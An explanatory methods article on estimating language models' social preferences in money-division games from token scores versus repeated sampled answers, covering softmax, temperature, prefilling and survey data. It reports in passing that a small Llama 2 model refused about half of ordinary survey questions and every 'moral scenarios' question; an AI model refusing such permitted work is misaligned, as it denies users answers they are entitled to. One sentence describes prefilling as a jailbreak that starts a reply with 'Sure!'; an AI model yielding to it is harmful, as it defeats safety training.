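# Token probabilities and sampled answers as data for estimating the social preferences of language models

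## The payoff weight and the two ways to observe a choice

Social preferences are preferences about what other people receive. Economists measure them by asking people to divide small sums of money, and in recent years they have asked language models the same questions. The simplest summary of the answers is a number called the payoff weight, which measures how much a dollar for the other party counts in the choice compared with a dollar for the chooser. Nobody pays the model, and it has nothing to spend money on, so the weight describes only how the model chooses, not what it wants, if it wants anything.

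To estimate the weight, a researcher needs the probability that a model picks each option, not just the option it usually picks. A model that shares 51 times in 100 and one that shares 99 times in 100 both favour sharing, but their weights may be far apart. With a human subject, the only way to get these probabilities is to ask the question repeatedly and count the answers. A language model computes a numerical score for every possible next piece of text before it produces any, so a researcher who can see those scores can calculate the probabilities from a single question. If the model's developer hides the scores, the researcher can still count repeated answers.

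### An early estimate from counted answers

An early estimate put the payoff weight at one half. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, had two versions of ChatGPT (the March 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) play classic economic games. They concluded that the chatbots act as if they maximise an average of their own and their partner's payoffs. *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, describes the procedure in detail. In the dictator game, one player divides 100 dollars and the other must accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. The remaining games with a partner were a trust game, a public goods game and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

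For most roles, the researchers collected answers from thirty separate conversations per model; for the Prisoner's Dilemma, they collected ninety valid answers. They discarded answers without a valid choice and, in the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, did not replace them. GPT-3.5 failed to give a valid choice about one time in eight in those games, so some of its results are based on fewer than thirty answers. As dictator, GPT-4 gave away exactly 50 dollars every time. GPT-3.5 gave away 35 dollars on average, and the human players in the comparison data gave away about 26.

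To turn such choices into a weight, Mei and colleagues wrote utility as b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff, so the payoff weight w is 1 − b. For each value of b, they calculated the highest expected utility a player could reach against partners who behave like the human sample. They then calculated what fraction of that maximum the chatbot's choices achieved, squared the shortfall, and averaged it over choices and games. The average was smallest at b = 0.5 (w = 0.5) for both chatbots and at b = 0.6 (w = 0.4) for the humans.

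The estimate of one half is imprecise. To two decimals, GPT-4's average error is 0.03 at both b = 0.5 and b = 0.6, and GPT-3.5's is 0.05 at both. The dictator game also pulls the estimate towards one half whatever the player does. The two payoffs in that game always add up to 100 dollars, so at b = 0.5 every division has the same utility and no choice can fall short of the best one. Human players kept about three quarters of the money and still have zero error in that game at b = 0.5. Mei and colleagues noted this indifference and refitted the data with a curved utility function, under which an even split has higher utility than an uneven one at equal weights. The best-fitting weight also varied by game. It was close to one half in most games but purely selfish (w = 0) in the ultimatum game, where a generous offer protects the proposer against a refusal.

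Developers have since replaced both snapshots many times, but later studies found a similar lean towards equal division, with exceptions. Xie et al. (2024) reported that chatbots emphasize fairness more than humans do, and that their payoff preferences may be inconsistent across games. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, ran the dictator game on open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Most offered close to half, but Google's Gemma 3 consistently kept everything. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1 percent of the pot when prompted to advise the player who divides the money, and more than 40 percent when prompted to be that player. So it is probably safer to treat a payoff weight as a property of a model and prompt together.

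### The payoff weight and its relatives

With w as the weight on the partner, the utility of a division of money is

V = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff

At w = 0 the partner's money is irrelevant, at w = 0.5 a dollar counts the same whoever gets it, and at w = 1 only the partner's money matters. A chooser with a negative w would pay to make the partner poorer.

A single weight assumes that the chooser's own position makes no difference, which is a strong assumption about people and may be one about models too. Somebody can be happy to give while richer than the partner and reluctant while poorer. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, therefore allowed the weight to change with position. In the notation of *Distribution*, a textbook chapter on the web, ρ (rho) is the weight on the partner when the chooser is ahead or level, and σ (sigma)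 is the weight when the chooser is behind:

V = (1 − ρ) × own payoff + ρ × partner's payoff, if own payoff ≥ partner's payoff

V = (1 − σ) × own payoff + σ × partner's payoff, if own payoff < partner's payoff

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, started from a different idea, that some people dislike inequality as such. For two people their utility function is

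V = own payoff − α × max(partner's payoff − own payoff, 0) − β × max(own payoff − partner's payoff, 0)

The parameter α (alpha) is how much utility the chooser loses for each dollar they have less than the partner, which economists tend to call envy. The parameter β (beta) is how much they lose for each dollar they have more, or guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β, and that β is at least 0 and below 1. The upper limit on β rules out a person who would throw away their own money just to reduce their lead.

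For two people, the two functions have the same structure. When the chooser is ahead, the envy term is zero and utility equals own payoff − β × (own payoff − partner's payoff). Collecting terms gives (1 − β) × own payoff + β × partner's payoff, so ρ = β. When the chooser is behind, the same step gives (1 + α) × own payoff − α × partner's payoff, so σ = −α. Guilt is thus a positive payoff weight and envy is a negative one. The single-weight utility is the special case ρ = σ = w.

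A single positive weight and Fehr-Schmidt envy make opposite predictions about a chooser who is behind. For example, suppose the options are 6 dollars each, or 5 for the chooser and 12 for the partner. At w = 0.5, the unequal division is worth 8.5 and the equal one 6, so the chooser gives up a dollar to get the unequal division. Under Fehr-Schmidt, the unequal division is worth 5 − 7α, which is below 6 for every permitted α, so the chooser refuses it. Only a selfish chooser, with w, α and β all zero, fits both functions everywhere.

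Charness and Rabin found that their human subjects cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially those of the worst off, than about reducing differences between payoffs. That counts against inequality aversion as a full account of human giving. The evidence for language models is less settled. However, Cook and colleagues fitted a Fehr-Schmidt function to their models' offers and found, in most cases, a stronger aversion to inequality than human experiments usually show.

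### Two menus

A menu is a set of options that a researcher shows the model. Two menus, each with a selfish option (Keep) and an equal one (Share), are enough to show how the estimation works. Each pair of numbers lists the model's payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Keep | Share | Utility gap in favour of Share | Weight at which the gap is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu 1 | (10, 2) | (7, 7) | 8w − 3 | 0.375 |
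| Menu 2 | (16, 0) | (12, 12) | 16w − 4 | 0.25 |

The gaps follow from the single-weight utility. On Menu 1, Keep is worth 10 × (1 − w) + 2 × w, or 10 − 8w, and Share is worth 7 at any weight because both parties get the same amount. The gap, Share minus Keep, is therefore 8w − 3. On Menu 2, Keep is worth 16 − 16w and Share is worth 12, so the gap is 16w − 4. Sharing gives the partner more per unit given up on Menu 2, where the chooser gives up 4 and the partner gains 12, than on Menu 1, where the chooser gives up 3 and the partner gains 5. A chooser with w = 0.3 would keep on Menu 1 and share on Menu 2.

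Sharing also increases the total on both menus, from 12 to 14 and from 16 to 24. This avoids the problem with the dictator game, where a chooser with w = 0.5 is indifferent. On these menus, the gaps at that weight are 1 and 4.

The chooser is ahead of the partner under Keep and level under Share, so these menus measure only ρ (or equivalently β). To estimate σ or envy, a researcher would have to add menus in which the partner comes out ahead.

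### From scores to choices

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the fixed list of all the tokens a model can use is its vocabulary. To choose the next token, the model first processes the whole prompt in a single computation, known as a forward pass, which ends with a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. That score is the token's logit, written u. If the prompt labels Keep as A and Share as B and asks for one letter, the two numbers of interest are the logits of the tokens "A" and "B", and the evidence about the preference lies in their difference:

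Δu = u(B) − u(A)

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) based their measurements of attitudes to financial risk on one-letter answers of this kind, with investment portfolios as the options. Their estimates therefore have no bearing on generosity, but the formulas that link scores to choices work for any kind of option.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax formula converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

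P(i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

Here P(i) is the probability of token i, and the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. If nearly all the probability falls on "A" and "B", the formula reduces to P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δu)). Logits of 21 and 20 give the same result as logits of 1 and 0, a probability of 0.73 for the option with the higher logit. The logarithm of P(B) / P(A), which is the log-odds gap between the two options, equals Δu exactly.

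The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, and users can usually adjust the draw. The temperature, τ (tau), divides every logit before the softmax:

P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

A logit difference of 1 between two tokens gives the preferred token a probability of 0.73 at temperature τ = 1, 0.88 at τ = 0.5 and 0.62 at τ = 2. As τ approaches zero, the model almost always samples the token with the highest logit, so repeated answers no longer show whether the preference was strong or slight. Mei and colleagues, Buchanan and Foster, and Manning and Horton (2026) all left the temperature at 1. Manning and Horton's *General Social Agents* used GPT-4o to simulate human players of economic games.

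Top-p truncation removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set S whose probabilities together exceed a threshold p, and rescales what is left:

P_S(i) = P(i) / Σ_{j in S} P(j) for tokens in S, and zero for all others

Top-p truncation can seriously distort a preference estimate. Suppose p = 0.9. If Share has probability 0.73, it does not reach the threshold alone, so Keep stays in the draw and nothing changes. If Share has probability 0.98, it does reach the threshold, so Keep drops out and the model answers Share every time. The sampled answers then lack the 2 percent of Keep responses that would have shown how strong the preference is. Buchanan and Foster set p to 1, which keeps the whole vocabulary, because they read logits as utilities using the softmax formula, which no longer holds under truncation.

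What remains is the link from logits to the payoff weight, and for this economists already had a tool. In a random-utility model, each option has a fixed utility, chance adds a random shock to it, and the chooser takes the option with the highest sum:

U_i = κ × V_i + τ × ε_i

V_i is the utility of option i, for instance the weighted average of payoffs above, and ε_i is the shock. The scale κ (kappa) is the number of logits per unit of utility. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a single hump and a longer tail on the right, the choice probabilities have exactly the softmax form, as Buchanan and Foster prove for language models. In a study of people, the shock stands for everything about the chooser that the researcher cannot see, whereas in a language model it is only the randomness of sampling.

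Under this model, the log-odds of Share over Keep at temperature 1 are κ times the utility gap. At w = 0.5 and κ = 1, the log-odds on the two menus are 1 and 4, and the probabilities of Share are 0.73 and 0.98. With the same weight on the partner's payoff but κ = 0.1, the probabilities fall to 0.52 and 0.60 because the choices follow utility only loosely.

Without a free κ, estimated weights can bunch near one half even when average gifts differ widely, as they did in the discrete-choice estimates that Mei and colleagues made alongside their main analysis. Their formula counts one dollar of utility as one logit unit in every game. For the dictator game it gave weights on the partner of 0.483 for humans, 0.491 for GPT-3.5 and 0.500 for GPT-4, although the average gifts were 26, 35 and 50 dollars. The fixed scale causes this bunching. At w = 0.4, keeping all 100 dollars would be worth 10 logit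 units more than an even split, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. Few sets of real answers are that one-sided, so any scatter in the gifts pulls the estimate towards one half.

If κ can vary, a single menu no longer determines the weight. On Menu 1, a weight of 0.5 with κ = 1 and a weight of about 0.44 with κ = 2 both produce a log-odds gap of 1. Menu 2 distinguishes them because the first combination produces a gap of 4 and the second a gap of 6.

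### Two observations of the same choice

Suppose a model has w = 0.5 and κ = 1, the temperature is 1, there is no truncation, and the model always answers with one of the two letters. A researcher who can see the logits shows it Menu 1 once. The logit for "B" is 1 higher than the logit for "A", so by the softmax formula the probability of Share is 0.73. Running the same prompt again would add no information, because the logits are a fixed function of the prompt.

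A researcher who sees only text has to present Menu 1 to the model in, say, twenty separate conversations and count how often it gives each answer. The expected number of Share answers is 14.6, so the count will probably be around fifteen, although thirteen or seventeen would not be surprising. A count of fifteen gives an estimated probability of 0.75 and a log-odds gap of 1.10, compared with 0.73 and 1 from the forward pass.

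## Reading choice probabilities from the model's token scores

The forward pass on Menu 1 gave an exact log-odds gap because each answer was a single token and the model never replied with anything except A or B. With real models, an answer can span several tokens and the reply can be something other than the listed options, so computing a choice probability from raw logits takes a few more steps.

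### From a prompt to a probability

Buchanan and Foster built their prompts from an instruction to reply with a letter only, a description of each option, and the unfinished sentence "I choose Option". With money in place of portfolios, Menu 1 could read: "You and another person will each receive some money. Choose the division you prefer and reply with A or B only. Option A gives you 10 dollars and the other person 2 dollars. Option B gives you 7 dollars and the other person 7 dollars." The two descriptions should have the same form, because a phrase like "7 dollars each" would hint at equality.

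Where the unfinished sentence goes depends on the researcher's access to the model. With open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster put it at the start of the model's reply, a technique called prefilling. The model processes the words as if it had already produced them, so the next token should be the letter. With models they could reach only through a company's servers, they put the same words at the end of the user's message, so the reply could start with something other than the letter.

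The researcher then runs one forward pass and records the logits for the position right after "Option". Each label usually has several tokens, because vocabularies tend to include "A" with and without a leading space, as well as lower-case versions. Buchanan and Foster counted every token that matches the label after trimming spaces and ignoring capitals. This gives seven tokens for A and eight for B in Llama 3.1, and six and five in Ministral 3. Ignoring capitals carries a small risk of counting the English article "a" as a choice of Option A. The article is unlikely right after "I choose Option", but it could easily be the first word of a reply that has no fixed beginning.

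Each of these tokens is a separate way of giving the same answer, so their probabilities add up. In logits, the addition takes the form of the log-sum-exp formula, where r runs over all the tokens that spell the label:

u(label) = log Σ_r exp(u_r)

(At temperatures other than 1, the researcher divides each logit by τ before taking the exponential and multiplies the logarithm by τ afterwards.)

Leaving tokens out can change the answer substantially. Suppose "A" has a logit of 20 with a leading space and 17 without one, while "B" has 20.4 and 20.3. The combined logits are about 20.05 for A and 21.04 for B, a gap of 1.0 in favour of B. Using only the versions with a leading space would give a gap of 0.4. If B is Share on Menu 1 and κ = 1, the full gap gives a payoff weight of 0.50, while the 0.4 gap gives 0.425.

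The last step is to renormalise, which means dividing each label's probability by the total for the menu:

P(B | menu) = P(B) / (P(A) + P(B))

Renormalising does not change the ratio of the two probabilities, so the log-odds gap is still the difference between the combined logits.

### The probability left outside the menu

P(A) and P(B) always add up to less than one, because the softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability. Buchanan and Foster call their sum the completeness index. On their portfolio menus, it was above 0.999 for Qwen 3 (in both sizes they tested), Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, and 0.996 for Gemma 2. It was 0.902 for Llama 3.1 8B and only 0.758 for Llama 3.1 70B.

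Almost a quarter of the larger Llama's probability went to tokens other than A or B, even though its reply already began with "I choose Option". Rewording the instructions in neutral synonyms lowered the combined probability of A and B further, to 0.670. Formatting may explain part of the shortfall. Buchanan and Foster note that some models learn to write in Markdown, a simple formatting language, and may put an asterisk before the letter for emphasis.

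Renormalising assumes that the missing probability would split between A and B in the same proportion as the observed probability. How much this assumption matters depends on how much probability is missing. For example, if the renormalised probability of Share on Menu 1 is 0.73 and the completeness index is 0.758, the model gives Share a probability of 0.554, Keep 0.204 and everything else 0.242. The probability of Share would be 0.55 if all the missing probability belonged to Keep, and 0.80 if it all belonged to Share. With κ = 1, the payoff weight could therefore lie anywhere between 0.40 and 0.55. At a completeness index of 0.999, assigning all the missing probability to either option moves the weight by less than 0.001.

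How to treat the missing probability also depends on where it went. If some of it went to an asterisk that precedes the letter, the researcher can add the asterisk to the reply, run another forward pass, and read the probabilities of A and B there. These are then multiplied by the asterisk's probability and added to the original ones. Refusals and proposals to split the money in some third way can't be recovered like this, because they choose neither option. A model may well be more likely to object when one of the options is conspicuously selfish. The missing probability would then vary with the options offered, and the renormalised figure would describe only the cases in which the model chooses A or B.

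Some researchers drop menus with a low index instead. Buchanan and Foster filter out unreadable answers and menus with low completeness, which leaves 200 pairs of menus for their main estimate for the smaller Llama 3.1, compared with 680 for each of the other open-weight models. Dropping menus is safe only if they resemble the ones that remain.

A model with a low index can still choose consistently. Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest completeness of all the models, yet it favoured the better portfolio every time one beat the other on both return and risk, and its rankings contained no cycles. The index measures how well the model keeps to the format. It would probably differ for divisions of money, which can raise moral objections that portfolios do not, so a researcher has to recompute it for each new set of menus.

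### Offers that take several tokens

In the dictator game, the model writes its offer as a whole number of dollars from 0 to 100. Some tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) store 37 as one token. Others split it into 3 and 7, so the logit for "3" covers an offer of 3 dollars and every offer from 30 to 39. In that case, the first token alone gives only the distribution of first digits.

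The way round this is to score the whole answer. The researcher supplies the tokens of "37" one after the other and reads off the probability of each, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The product is the probability of the string, or in logarithms:

log P(answer) = Σ_t log P(token t | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

If "3" has a probability of 0.20 and "7" has a probability of 0.05 after "3", the string "37" has a probability of 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. Ding (2026), in *JET*, describes software that scores each answer on a fixed list this way and then divides each probability by the total for the list. The software processes the prompt once and reuses the result for every answer. This and a change in how it clears its memory made the runs about 2.2 times as fast in Ding's tests, with identical output.

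One problem with scoring amounts of money is that "3" is both a complete answer and the beginning of others, such as "30". Suppose the model produces the digit "3" with probability 0.20 and stops there one time in ten. The probability that it offers 3 dollars is then 0.02, but a score based on the digit alone would be 0.20. The score therefore has to include whatever ends the number, such as a full stop or a closing quotation mark. Ding's scores omit the token that ends the reply, which causes no error as long as no answer on the list is the beginning of another.

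A second problem is that there are many ways to write the same offer. "37", "$37", "37 dollars" and "thirty-seven" are different strings, and Ding's method does not add their probabilities together. If the candidate list contains only "37" and "50", and the model tends to write round amounts as digits and odd ones in words, the comparison will favour 50 for reasons unrelated to generosity. Adding or duplicating a candidate also changes the other candidates' shares of the total.

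Longer answers also tend to score lower, since every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a three-token description of Keep has a total probability of 0.51, and a six-token description of Share has 0.26. The difference in length alone creates a log-odds gap of 0.67 in favour of Keep, enough to lower the estimated weight on Menu 1 by about 0.08 at κ = 1.

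A common correction for answer length is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, and this choice can change a published score. The correction seems like a mistake when estimating payoff weights, because the result is no longer the probability that the language model gives the answer, which the random-utility model requires. It is better to write options of equal length or to use letters.

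Whether one scores answer letters or full answer text can affect results more than the choice of model. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five models on hard school science questions under two common prompt styles, one that scores the text of each answer and one that lists lettered options and scores the letters. Mixtral 8x7B got 56.7 percent right with answer text and 81.3 percent with letters. The older GPT-NeoX-20B got 38.0 percent with answer text and 26.6 percent with letters, which is close to guessing among four options. A distortion of this size in a payoff weight could easily go unnoticed, because a menu of payoffs has no right answer to check against.

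Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, avoided comparing unequal strings by scoring every option on the same word. They described three strategies worth 5, 10 and 20 points, ended the prompt with "A1 is", and recorded the probability that the next word was "best". They did the same for the other two strategies, then repeated the procedure with "worst". Only a few of the 19 models gave "best" a higher probability for strategies with more points, and one of those, Phi-2, did not show the reverse pattern for "worst".

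Using a fixed word makes the options comparable, and the check with "worst" is good. But the three probabilities of "best" come from three different prompts and do not add up to one, so we can use them to rank the options but not to estimate how often the model would choose each. In a money game, it is also unclear whom the option should be best for.

Lettered menus avoid nearly all of these problems, which is the main reason to prefer them to free dictator offers when estimating a payoff weight. However, models often favour a particular letter or position regardless of the content. A researcher who needs results comparable with the classic dictator game can still score the amounts, but handling the different ways of writing each number will probably take longer than the economic analysis.

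### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Even a carefully computed probability for "A" is useful only if the model would go on to answer "A". Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested this on six older models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They compared the option whose letter had the highest first-token probability with the option the model gave in its full reply, which they wrote no part of and labeled with a classifier. The table shows how often the two differed on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, when the prompt asked for a single letter.

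| Model | First token and text disagree | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Opinion questions, which are closer to questions about sharing money because they have no right answer, produced similar or worse results. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the mismatch rate was 66.2 percent for the smallest version of Llama 2 and 13.3 percent for the largest. Many of the mismatches were refusals, but a considerable share were not. The smallest Llama 2 refused to answer about half of the survey questions, although its first-token probabilities still favored one of the options. It also refused every question in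 the MMLU subject called "moral scenarios".

Disagreement between the first-token and written answers fell for five of the six models when Wang and colleagues moved from a loose prompt to one that told the model to start with a single letter. Showing the model an example of the format was often worse than giving it a strict instruction. The example's answer was C, and the first-token method then picked C about 85 percent of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32 percent under the strict instruction. The written answers were spread much more evenly. An example reply in a money menu could bias the token scores in the same way, and the researcher would have no correct answers to check them against.

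Newer and larger models probably follow format instructions better, as the trend within Llama 2 suggests, so the rates are mostly of historical interest. Polite openings, refusals, and letters that do not mean what they seem to can still cause disagreement, so they are worth checking for in any model.

### What prefilling repairs

Prefilling is the obvious remedy, and *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) measures how well it works. The paper distinguishes two faults. In misalignment, the most probable first token is not a label, as when a reply opens with "I believe". In misinterpretation, the first token looks like a label but begins a sentence, as in "A possible answer could be C".

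Researchers started each reply with the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and compared the results with those for an ordinary prompt. On MMLU, this opening raised the share of questions for which Llama 3.1 8B's most probable token was a valid label from 9.5 to 99.3 percent. Qwen 2 7B's share rose from 85.9 to 97.0 percent. The opening worked less well for Mistral-Nemo, which rose from 27.6 to 61.9 percent, and Phi-4, which rose from 10.7 to 41.2 percent. On Social IQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations, Phi-4 reached 93.3 percent with the opening, but Mistral-Nemo fell slightly, from 56.5 to 53.9 percent.

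A researcher therefore cannot assume that a prefilled reply puts a letter first. The completeness index is the natural check. It is stricter than the share of valid top tokens because a label can be the most probable token and still have less than half the probability.

To test whether prefilling also reduces misinterpretation, Cappelletti and colleagues looked at the token after the label. If a model is using the letter as its answer, the next token should be predictable, such as a full stop. They divided the number of different second tokens by the share of valid first tokens, and the result fell in every model they reported. This measure somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because it falls when the share of valid tokens rises, even if the number of different second tokens stays the same. The reported figures imply that this number fell from about 42 to about 5 for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU,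 but stayed at roughly 5 for Mistral-Nemo.

Cappelletti and colleagues also compared prefilled first tokens with freely written answers, which other models then sorted into options. The accuracy was often about the same. Methods with equal accuracy can still give different answers, though. In the table above, Mistral 7B v0.1 has nearly the same accuracy by both methods, yet the two methods disagree on 15 percent of the questions. To estimate a payoff weight, the methods need to agree on each menu, and comparing their accuracies cannot show whether they do.

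Prefilling can also change what the researcher is measuring. It began as an attack on safety training, in which someone starts the model's reply with a phrase like "Sure!" so that the model continues with material it would otherwise refuse to produce. With money menus, prefilling can produce a letter when the model would otherwise have declined to choose or replied with a question about who the other person is. The estimated weight then describes a forced choice that a user might never see.

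### Exact scores against delivered text

The main advantages of token scores over sampled answers are greater precision and fewer model runs. One forward pass gives even the small probabilities that a handful of repeated answers would miss. Buchanan and Foster needed 1,360 forward passes per open-weight model for their main estimates, one for each of 680 menus and one for each menu's mirrored version. For a model without visible scores, they planned twenty queries for each of 800 presentations, or 16,000 in all.

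The logits depend slightly on the hardware and software that compute them, which limits how exact the choice probabilities are. Ding ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same type of graphics card with two software backends, and the top choice changed on 328 of 14,042 questions, or 2.3 percent. Such changes are most likely when two options are nearly tied. They are a small problem compared with a missing label token, but a careful report of token scores would still name the backend.

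The argument against using token scores is that chatbot users see only text, which may contain a refusal, a compromise or a different choice from the one with the highest first-token probability. Wang and colleagues concluded that researchers should inspect the written answers as well. Buchanan and Foster interpret their scores more narrowly, as a model's default preference before any reasoning.

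These positions can be reconciled because they suit different questions. Researchers who want to know how a model weighs two payoffs when it must choose immediately should use the token scores, provided that completeness is high. For predicting what an assistant will do with a customer's money, they should start from the generated text. In either case, it takes little effort to generate full replies without prefilling on a few dozen menus and count how often the model chooses the option with the higher token score. If the replies and scores often disagree, the payoff weight estimated from the scores does not describe the model's ordinary answers.

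### Which providers show the scores

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record every logit. Commercial models usually run on the provider's servers, and customers use an API to send them requests from their own software. Biderman and colleagues note that many APIs do not expose log-probabilities at all.

Published accounts conflict on access to token probabilities from the largest providers. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the morals of fables and compared generated answers with token probabilities where these were available. Buchanan and Foster describe the access they had a year later.

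| Provider | Marcuzzo and colleagues (2025) | Buchanan and Foster (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, none for o3-mini | None |
| Anthropic | None for Claude 3.5 | None |
| Google | None for Gemini 2.0 Flash | First-token log-probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |

Different models can't easily explain the disagreement about OpenAI, because both papers used GPT-4o. Marcuzzo and colleagues reported an accuracy of 81.5 percent computed from the log-probabilities, close to the 83.0 percent from generated tokens, so the access must have existed in 2025. Either OpenAI withdrew it before the summer of 2026 or Buchanan and Foster's statement is too broad. The disagreement about Google may arise because Marcuzzo and colleagues sent all their requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. An intermediary can lack a feature that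 the provider itself offers.

Neither paper cites a provider's documentation on this point or covers models released after the summer of 2026. The only claim that appears in both is that Anthropic does not provide token probabilities. It is therefore unclear what OpenAI and Google offer for their current models in late 2026. A researcher can find out by checking the provider's documentation and sending one test request to the exact model version.

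A list of the 20 most likely tokens is usually enough for a two-option menu. The API returns log-probabilities instead of logits, but the difference between the two options' log-probabilities is the same log-odds gap. Marcuzzo and colleagues found the answer labels consistently among the top 20. If one label is missing, its probability cannot be higher than that of the last token on the list, which puts a lower bound on the gap. For example, if A has probability 0.98, the twentieth token has 0.0001, and B is a single token, the log-odds in favour of A are at least about 9.2. For a dictator offer with 101 possible amounts, the list would often not include every amount.

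## Sampling repeated answers, with and without written reasoning

When a model's token scores are hidden, the only way to estimate its choice probabilities is to sample its answer repeatedly and count the results. Repeated sampling is also necessary when a model reasons in writing before it answers, even if the scores are visible, because the scores for the final letter depend on the reasoning it has written.

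### Running the queries

Each query should start a new conversation. A model that has its earlier answers in context may repeat them or avoid repeating them, and either way the answers are no longer independent observations. Buchanan and Foster sent every query in an isolated session for this reason.

Combining several menus in one prompt can change the choices. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave four models 25 budgets to divide between themselves and another player, with exchange rates that varied from budget to budget. They measured how closely the choices fit a single utility function, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. When they asked for all 25 decisions in one reply instead of one at a time, the score fell from 0.968 to 0.756 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.994 to 0.889 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3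 hardly changed. In the one-at-a-time version, the earlier decisions stayed in the conversation, as they would in a human subject's memory. That makes sense for a comparison with people, but estimating choice probabilities by counting repeated answers requires an empty context for each answer.

Temperature and top-p should both be 1, but in practice the temperature varies a lot. Of the twelve published experiments that Wang, Yao and colleagues reviewed, five used a temperature of 1, three used 0, one used 0.7, and two tried several values.

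Wang, Yao and colleagues recommend using each provider's default temperature, partly because they and others found no significant differences in behaviour between temperatures. But their own test measured the consistency of choices, and a model can be equally consistent at two temperatures while its choice probabilities differ. The defaults they used were 1 for GPT-4o, 0.7 for Qwen, 0.6 for Llama and 0.3 for DeepSeek. A model with a log-odds gap of 1 on Menu 1 would share 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97 percent at 0.3. If the answer is a single token, the researcher can undo this effect by multiplying the estimated log-odds by the temperature. Without this correction, a comparison between models is partly a comparison between their default settings. In the games Wang, Yao and colleagues ran, DeepSeek had the lowest temperature and its answers varied least. Temperature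 can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's answers varied most, although GPT-4o and Qwen had higher temperatures.

They also advise fixing the random seed, the number that starts the software's sequence of random draws, so that others can replicate the results. When repeating a menu, a researcher should use and record a different seed for each repetition, because with a single seed all twenty answers could be copies of the same draw.

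The researcher then turns each reply into a choice, using a rule written before the data come in. For one-letter answers, it is enough to remove spaces and punctuation and accept the reply only if A or B remains. A reply that contains reasoning will usually mention both letters, so the researcher should ask for the final choice in a fixed format and read only that. Wang, Yao and colleagues had the models put their choices in the games inside double square brackets. They treated a reply as invalid if the model refused, ignored the format or gave a number outside the permitted range.

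Researchers commonly discard invalid replies and keep sampling until they have enough valid ones. Wang, Yao and colleagues collected 100 valid answers per game this way. They recommend reporting the proportion of invalid replies, which only four of the twelve published studies did. Buchanan and Foster also exclude invalid replies from their counts and report the share of valid replies as the completeness index. On their portfolio menus, the index was 0.998 for GPT-4o, 0.970 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.964 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

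Suppose twenty queries on Menu 1 produce 12 Share answers, 4 Keep answers and 4 refusals. Among valid answers, the estimated probability of Share is 12/16, or 0.75. It would be 0.60 if every refusal counted as Keep and 0.80 if every refusal counted as Share. Replacing the refusals with new queries would make the 0.75 estimate more precise but would not narrow the range from 0.60 to 0.80. So the record for each menu should include the number of queries, the count for each option, and the numbers of refusals and other unreadable replies.

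### The error in a count

If the model shares with probability p and the n valid answers are independent, the number of Share answers follows a binomial distribution. The observed proportion then has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). To convert this to log-odds, multiply by the slope of log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1/(p(1 − p)). The result is

standard error of the log-odds ≈ 1 / √(n p (1 − p))

On Menu 1, with p = 0.73 and twenty answers, the standard error is about 0.50. The true gap is 1, so an estimate within two standard errors could be anywhere from about 0 to 2. If κ is known to be 1, this range corresponds to payoff weights from 0.375 to 0.625. At a weight of 0.375 the model would be indifferent between the two options, so twenty answers are barely enough to establish that it favours sharing.

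Halving the error takes four times as many answers, and reducing it to 0.1 on Menu 1 would take about 510. Studies rarely need that precision on any one menu, because they estimate one weight from many menus together. Buchanan and Foster raised their usual 20 repetitions to 25 when checking whether a model's rankings formed cycles, and to 50 when testing the effect of adding a third option.

A researcher can also use the formula to decide which menus to query most. When κ = 1, the information one answer gives about the payoff weight w is p(1 − p) times the square of the rate at which the utility gap grows with w. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the choice becomes one-sided. The utility gap grows by 8 per unit of w on Menu 1 and by 16 on Menu 2. At w = 0.5, the information per answer is 12.6 for Menu 1 and 4.5 for Menu 2, so if κ is known, one answer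 to Menu 1 gives nearly as much information as three answers to Menu 2, despite the larger sums on Menu 2. When κ is unknown, the researcher still needs both menus.

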